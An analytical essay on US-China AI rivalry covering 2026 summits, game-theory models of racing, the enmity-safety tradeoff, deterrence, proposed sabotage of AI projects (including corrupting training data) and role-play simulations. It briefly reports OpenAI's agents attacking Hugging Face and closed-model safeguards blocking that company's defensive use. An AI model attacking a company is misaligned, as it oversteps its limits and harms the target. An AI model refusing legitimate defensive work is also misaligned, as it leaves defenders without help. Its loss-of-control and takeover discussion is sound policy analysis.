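In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing. Governments that hear it may feel less secure and become less willing to talk about safety. If enough of them act on it, the race becomes real and developers have a reason to cut corners. They also worried about what a winner would do with the power it gained. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation, for example as a shared benefit.

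A year later, Rogers similarly warned in *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?* (2019) that assuming a race would narrow governments' options, and he recommended slowing AI development. But he was certain that Xi's China had "no intention of accepting continued American stewardship" of the international order. Rogers rejected the word "race" but shared the view of China that leads many others to use it.

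More writers have since contributed to the Cambridge argument in the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), including the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. The anthology challenges the idea that AI is a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, 2026) argues that the idea of an AI arms race persists partly because people wrongly project competition between companies onto their countries. The leading AI companies are fighting for market share, which is close to a real race. The essay argues that this confusion does most harm to countries other than the US and China, because it makes AI policy look like a choice between the two. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so no country can avoid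 depending on others. Instead of choosing a side, Vietnam has supported a national company, FPT, and models in its own language while keeping foreign partners.

Defenders of race language reply that it describes an existing rivalry. The US government, not a company, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Bennett School essay itself objects that Washington uses its control of global infrastructure to punish countries that don't serve American interests. Both points make it harder to treat the contest between states as a misreading of competition between companies.

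American officials also point to distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

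The accusation of distillation shows that American officials see a rivalry, but it concerns companies, which had commercial reasons to copy a better product. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are catching up, then Chinese progress depends on American progress, and slower American progress would probably slow Chinese companies too, contrary to the claim that China won't slow down.

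The order of events doesn't prove much for either side of this debate. Americans talked about an AI race for years before the 2022 controls, which fits the idea that language creates rivalry. But they may have been describing early signs of a rivalry that would have grown anyway. The autumn of 2026 offers a better comparison, because the controls did not ease even though the leaders' language became much friendlier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent defending the restrictions after the meeting. Hostile language may well have helped to start the policy, but a few months of friendlier language were not enough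 to change it.

### How Beijing reads American policy

Chinese leaders and Party writers tend to treat American fears about Chinese AI as a pretext. In 2026, Xi, Yang Jianlei and Qing Yuan all criticised American restrictions and described China's pursuit of self-reliance as a sensible response to pressure. Jervis described this pattern, in which a government considers its own motives obvious and doubts that its rival could be afraid.

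Publications meant for foreign readers can be more balanced. After the September summit, the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) by the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná. Paraná argues that American restrictions strengthen China's efforts to become self-reliant, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. He compares the result to a security dilemma and points out that neither side has to want escalation for it to happen.

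Paraná also calls talk of a race "performative", meaning it can help bring about the race it describes. His example is OpenAI, which has called AI a race that America "can and must win" while asking for infrastructure and favourable policies. He gives no comparable Chinese example, although China's current five-year plan uses similarly competitive language. His essay shows which criticisms of the rivalry a state magazine will print in English, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders believe in private because he is a foreign academic.

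The trade in Nvidia's H200 chips fits his description fairly well. Chinese companies have ordered few of them, which Bessent explained as part of an attempt to build a Chinese chip industry. He may be right, but the November restrictions also gave Chinese buyers a new reason not to depend on Washington. Washington can therefore interpret the low orders as ambition when Beijing considers them a precaution. Still, Chinese governments have wanted self-reliance since Mao's time, so a more reassuring American policy would probably have slowed the effort rather than ended it.

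The two governments also disagree about whether Chinese AI is a danger. Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. But Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model to defend the company when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked the team from using them for that purpose.

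China has used such experiences to win support abroad. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not be used to deny technology to others. American officials who hear this may conclude that China talks about safety as a tactic against export controls, just as Chinese officials suspect the United States of using security as a pretext for acting against China.

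### The summits of September and November 2026

Governments can try to stop a spiral by telling each other what they intend, but a state planning to race has a strong incentive to deny it. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, such as promises, which any government can send whether or not it means them, from indices, which are harder to fake because they are tied to what a government can or will do. A friendly speech about AI is a signal, while a staffed office that answers calls about AI incidents would be closer to an index.

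Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A few days before the Washington meeting, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal. This made the proposal simpler but left Beijing's main complaint unaddressed.

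On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump may have been right that neither government wanted to slow down, but Xi was asking for cooperation on safety.

The two governments then published separate records of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains almost the same sentences, with "AI" in place of every "SI".

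The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese record doesn't support this, but the difference is reassuring in one respect. Chinese officials translated Trump's term as "AI", which showed that they understood it as a new name for an old subject. If they had taken it literally, they might have concluded that Washington was running a government programme to build superintelligence.

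The channel took longer to set up than to announce. On 3 October, a week after both governments had recorded their agreement, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still wrote that Washington was going to propose an emergency alert system. In November Bessent spoke in New York about the dialogue, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, but had not committed to slowing down. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

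Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two men as far apart on AI. The next day, as Thibodeau notes, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found little of substance in the press conference beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

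Bessent was more specific, but he described the military part of the agreement in several ways during one interview. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but might be allowed under the third. None of the rules specifies how much a person has to do, so even the 20-second approvals that the Israeli officer described might satisfy them.

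The Chinese account is shorter. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries Xinhua's report, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. The report does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It mentions "super intelligence" once, in a list of areas where Trump wanted more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

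| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | The two sides held a first round in September; the next was still due on 17 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both sides agreed to set it up | The same | On 17 November its staffing and procedures were still unclear |
| Joint guardrails | Trump announced them on 20 November | Absent from Xinhua's report, though Xi called for coordination on AI risks | Trump gave few details |
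| People in military decisions | Bessent announced the agreement on 20 November | Absent from Xinhua's report | On 28 November neither side had explained how it would work |

Xinhua's report of the meeting between Trump and Xi did not mention their 2026 agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. Chinese reports of such meetings are often brief, so the omission doesn't mean that Beijing denies the agreement. But both governments included the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in their own accounts. The omission in 2026 therefore suggests that the new agreement was looser, or that Beijing did not want to commit itself in public. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

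The United States and China did understand some of each other's signals. Both governments recorded the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, and China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first talks took place. Officials on both sides also seem to have understood that they were discussing accidents and misuse rather than the pace of AI development. The public can't tell whether they understood each other on military AI, because only one side has described an agreement.

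The United States and China made faster progress on trade. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was a relatively easy subject and that early results there could build trust. An AI incident channel requires more trust, because a government that uses it to report a serious failure also reveals something about what its models can do, and a suspicious rival could treat the report as intelligence.

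The most useful agreement for preventing a military misunderstanding may be a memorandum on crisis communication that doesn't mention AI. In September the Chinese and US armed forces agreed to conclude one "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the friendship between the two leaders. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border or fired by mistake, officers would need to explain it within minutes, before the other side decided it was deliberate.

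## When a state's goals make racing rational

Two governments could understand each other perfectly and still race. If both want superintelligence and believe that the first to build it could dominate everyone else, each has a reason to hurry. Realists go further and expect any state that wants to survive to join such a race, whatever its strategic culture. Their case is strong for a state that sees a rival already racing, but weaker for the state that starts the race, because its choice depends more on how much its leaders want to lead.

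### The realist argument

No world government protects states from each other. A state can't be sure what its rivals intend, and a friendly state may later get hostile leaders. Each state therefore has to provide for its own survival, which depends on its strength relative to others. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who set out the modern version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), expected states to copy their rivals' most successful weapons and methods, because those that didn't would suffer.

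Superintelligence could make this pressure extreme because it might keep designing better weapons of every kind, whereas a better missile gives its owner only one advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the possible result a "strategic monopoly", in which one state controls the fate of all the others. They compare that state to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that if only the United States had superintelligence, Chinese leaders would expect the Communist Party to fall or China to stop being a great power.

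Under these conditions, a state's other goals would hardly matter because it would have to secure its survival first. A government may want AI for hospitals, factories or censorship, but it can't count on keeping any of them if a rival can dictate terms.

The history of nuclear weapons supports this argument. Between 1945 and 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested atomic bombs, despite very different political systems and military traditions. Mao called the bomb a paper tiger in 1946, but China tested one in 1964. But some states that could have built a bomb did not. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and Japan and West Germany relied on American protection. Realists can explain these cases too, but only if they accept that a state may be able to survive without matching its rivals' weapons.

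The argument for racing therefore holds only if superintelligence can be built, whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage, and other states have no better protection than building it themselves.

### A two-state game

A simple game shows how these beliefs combine. It is an illustration built for this text, and its numbers are made up. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and only spreading existing AI. If neither races, both score zero. The other scores depend on five quantities:

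- C is the cost of racing, including the other uses of AI that a state gives up.
- p is how likely leaders think it is that superintelligence is both attainable and decisive.
- G is the gain from being first.
- L is the loss if the rival is first.
- R is the loss each state expects from an accident, such as losing control of the system, if anyone races.

If both states race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one state's score in each case.

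| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State doesn't race | 0 | −p(L + R) |
| State races | p(G − R) − C | p((G − L)/2 − R) − C |

Starting a race is rational when p(G − R) is greater than C. Following a rival into one is rational when p(G + L)/2 is greater than C, because the follower trades certain defeat for an even chance of victory. R doesn't affect the follower's choice, because once the rival is racing, both states face the accident whether or not the second one joins.

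Suppose G is 60, L is 100, and R and C are both 20. A state will start a race if its leaders put p above 0.5, but it will follow a rival into one if they put p above 0.25.

| p | Neither races | State races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −12 | −24 | −28 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −4 | −48 | −36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4 | −72 | −44 |

When p is 0.2, a state does better by staying out, whatever its rival does. When p is 0.6, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score −44 when they could have scored zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 0.4, each state does better by staying out if its rival stays out and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because the outcome depends on what each side expects from the other.

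### How goals and beliefs change the game

Now suppose a state places little value on leadership, so that G is 10 and everything else stays the same. This state never starts a race, even if its leaders are certain that superintelligence is attainable and decisive, because the expected loss from an accident outweighs the gain from leading. But it still follows a rival into a race if its leaders put p above about 0.36, because it has almost as much reason to fear defeat as a more ambitious state does.

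If an ambitious state and a state of the other kind both put p at 0.6, the ambitious one starts racing and the other follows. An outside observer might conclude that both wanted to dominate. Realists are right that the second state's culture did not keep it out of the race, but if both states had been like the second and had trusted each other, neither would have started one.

Goals also affect how much suspicion it takes to set off a race. When p is 0.4, the ambitious state should race if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will. The less ambitious state should race only if it puts that chance above 92%. The same misreading of a rival could therefore lead the ambitious state to race but not the less ambitious one.

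Strategic culture can influence several of these quantities through the three beliefs in Johnston's scheme. Believing that one side's gain is the other's loss would raise L, believing that force is effective would raise G, and believing that conflict is normal would make leaders more likely to expect a rival to race. The American government's talk of dominance suggests a higher G than the Chinese government's emphasis on productivity does, but nobody has measured G for either government.

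Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that how strategic a technology is depends partly on the strategy of the state that wants it, which gives another reason why G can differ. A country that relies on its army needs different assets from one that relies on trade or on the appeal of its films. Similarly, a government that expects its power to come from better factories may gain less from the first superintelligence than one that expects to need military supremacy.

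Leaders also have to decide whether defeat would be worse than disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project, later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He would go ahead with the first atomic test only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Some Americans in the Cold War took the opposite view, with the slogan "Better dead than Red". Both attitudes existed in the same country within a few years, so a fixed national trait can't explain the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would also risk disaster to avoid defeat, and accept a chance of losing control above 10%.

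L depends partly on who holds power, which weakens a possible realist reply that L is what matters and that power determines it. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threatened the United States less than five North Korean ones. Canada would probably fear an American superintelligence less than China would, although it could overpower either country.

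Private funding can also make racing rational. In the United States, private investors already pay for most of the work that might lead to superintelligence. If this cut the government's cost from 20 to 5, the state in the original example would start a race at any p above 0.125. Such a government could support racing even if it had little faith in superintelligence and its strategic culture was not unusually ambitious.

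The game is much simpler than reality. Each state decides once and acts as a single person, although companies make many of the real decisions. Both states put the same value on p, although an American government might believe in superintelligence before a Chinese one did. China's leaders might also raise their estimate if they saw Americans racing, because they assumed the Americans knew something. The game also assumes that a second racer doesn't make an accident any worse. If joining the race added 60 to the expected loss from an accident, a state would never gain by following the other into it.

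In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in which a state's caution does affect the danger to everyone. Each state can pause to make its AI as safe as possible or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing is the best choice even when the rival races. If they are less worried, both states race, especially when they are nearly equal in capability. Between these levels of concern, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the stronger state may pause while the weaker one tries to overtake it. This last case doesn't fit the present well, because China has much less computing power than the United States but has not made superintelligence a national target.

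The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, so it measures opinion rather than the danger itself. It is also 50,000 times Compton's limit. Roussel and colleagues think that officials and the public are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a pause more likely. In the simple game, however, greater worry affects only the state that would start the race. Raising R from 20 to 40 removes its reason to start but does not stop a state already responding to a rival.

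### Enmity and safety

States or companies in a race may also make accidents more likely by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

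A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level can be as high as its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

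| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The middle row shows why. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by taking the extra risk. The leader can't raise its safety to 0.5, because the second team could then win with a safety of almost 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

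The three rows differ only in how much the teams mind losing to each other. Strategic culture could therefore affect safety even when it does not affect whether states race. A pair of hostile states and a pair of friendly ones could both compete to build superintelligence first, but the friendly pair could take more care. Enmity is not entirely cultural, however, since a team may reasonably mind losing to a rival that could destroy it.

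The formula also applies to chip controls, which American officials defend as a way to preserve their country's lead. If a policy doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. The actual figures are unknown, and the model overstates the danger because it assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. But whether a bigger lead gives the leader more time for safety also depends on how the other side reacts to the policy that produces it.

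Less intuitively, information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader cuts precautions when the other team is close behind.

Some security scholars would welcome more information about rivals' progress. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps is mostly concerned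 with war, and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents. Both could be right, because openness about capabilities might make war less likely but also lead engineers to rush and cause more accidents.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. A state with superintelligence could not simply impose its will on a rival that could still destroy its cities. The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will remove this threat. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every enemy weapon in an operation it could not fully test beforehand. Even without AGI, the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

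Simple arithmetic supports him. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 separate launchers, it would destroy all of them only about 5% of the time. On average, three would survive. A superintelligence might get around this by finding a single flaw, perhaps in the command system, that let it disable every launcher at once. This is why disconnected networks and several independent ways of giving orders matter so much.

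Hendrycks and colleagues suggest other ways around nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that reveal submarines or a missile defence that stops every retaliatory strike. They also describe "subnuclear" weapons, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. Such a weapon would give its owner a great advantage but leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state could still resist demands that threatened its vital interests. If so, the realist argument for racing whatever the consequences would be much weaker.

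Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The point is fair, but it applies to confident believers as well as sceptics. If nobody can say what a superintelligence could do, leaders have no good reason to put p near 0 or near 1. That leaves middling values, where the game depends most on leaders' goals and their trust in each other.

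A decisive advantage also requires a lead that lasts. Even if superintelligence could eventually produce weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent, rivals might build or steal their own superintelligence before those weapons were ready. Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. Even during those four years, the monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which stayed in Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The comparison is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small.

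False beliefs could still produce a race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. In the game, p is what leaders believe, so both states race if their leaders put it at 0.6, even if Fearon is right that the true figure is close to zero.

### Why a decisive advantage could be a reason not to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that states care most about survival. They argue that if both are true, racing endangers the state that does it.

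The first danger is war. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. China might not attack if its leaders didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race against them. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but a project that needs so many chips, buildings and people would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the American lead could not provide extra time for safety.

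The second danger is losing control of the AI. An advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, because slow progress would let other countries keep up. But fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and losing control is especially dangerous when the system can defeat every army.

The third danger is that whoever controlled a system strong enough to dominate foreign powers could also dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman worry about American democracy, but leaders of the Chinese Communist Party would have a similar problem. They have spent decades making sure that no general or company becomes strong enough to challenge them.

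Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. In the two-state game above, with p at 0.4, the ambitious state needs to be at least 75% sure that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect verification could be enough, but how imperfect it can be depends on numbers that nobody knows.

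They also describe how a state that puts survival first could still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build superintelligence. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

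Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide that assurance. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres in the world, which satellites can see, and governments could keep military computing elsewhere to protect their secrets. This is the weakest part of their case, because AI companies already use enormous data centres for commercial models, and Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from external signs what a data centre is computing. He suggests that inspectors ask each country to account for how it uses its computing power and try to keep the unexplained amount small. That might work for the biggest sites, but Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many smaller ones.

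### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect that satellites would quickly spot the site and that China would act before the project succeeded. But they have little faith in treaties and rely on threats instead. They think any state that comes close to a strategic monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

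Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to hidden interference, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a rival could attack the cooling and power systems, first with software and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the order of these steps, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres to be built far from cities.

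In the two-state game, if a rival could stop half of all attempts to build superintelligence, the ambitious state's expected benefit from racing alone would fall by half, and starting a race would no longer be worthwhile at any value of p. To pose this threat, a state would need only spies, hackers and a credible willingness to use them, even if it didn't share its rival's ambition or match its spending. If the threat is believable, survival doesn't require every state to pursue superintelligence, so the central step in the realist argument fails even under realist assumptions.

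The threat of sabotage is probably not believable. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that mutual sabotage is already the norm between AI powers, but a government would first have to know which project was close to superintelligence. A spy who got that far might prefer to copy the model rather than damage it. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over what looks like harmless research. They expect states would take more risks if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

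The record of attacks on nuclear programmes partly supports these doubts. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China can, so an American president would have to be very sure that a Chinese data centre was dangerous before attacking it openly.

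### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody has seen states race to superintelligence, but researchers have watched people simulate such a race in a role-playing game. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies compete to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

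Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn of a game, which counts against the idea that one state will get far ahead. But players behaved as if a lead would be decisive. A side usually consisted of a government and its own country's companies, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events, and it could quickly change who was ahead.

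Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement when the organisers asked each side in secret whether it would comply. Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it themselves. No team chose to delay the release of its most powerful AI because of safety concerns, although the organisers offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well.

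These games are better evidence of how people think about a race than of how governments would behave in one. The organisers designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players also knew the game was about to end, so they had little reason to protect their reputations, while real governments usually have to deal with each other afterwards. Someone who expects superintelligence to give one state permanent control might answer that real leaders would be in the same position as the players.

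The games show even less about strategic culture. Most took place online or in Britain or the United States, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list none in China. Players usually portrayed China as consistent and close to its companies, and the United States as distracted by elections. These portrayals may be accurate, or they may only reflect what people interested in AI safety, mostly in the West, expect of the two countries.

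The organisers were more worried afterwards that a race could lead to war. They were also more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states, and they now consider such guarantees essential for both political systems. In the two-state game, a guarantee would make defeat less bad. If it reduced L from 100 to 40, the ambitious state would follow a rival into a race only when p was above 0.4, instead of 0.25. But the guarantee would have to hold after one side no longer needed to keep it, and realists doubt that any promise between states could.
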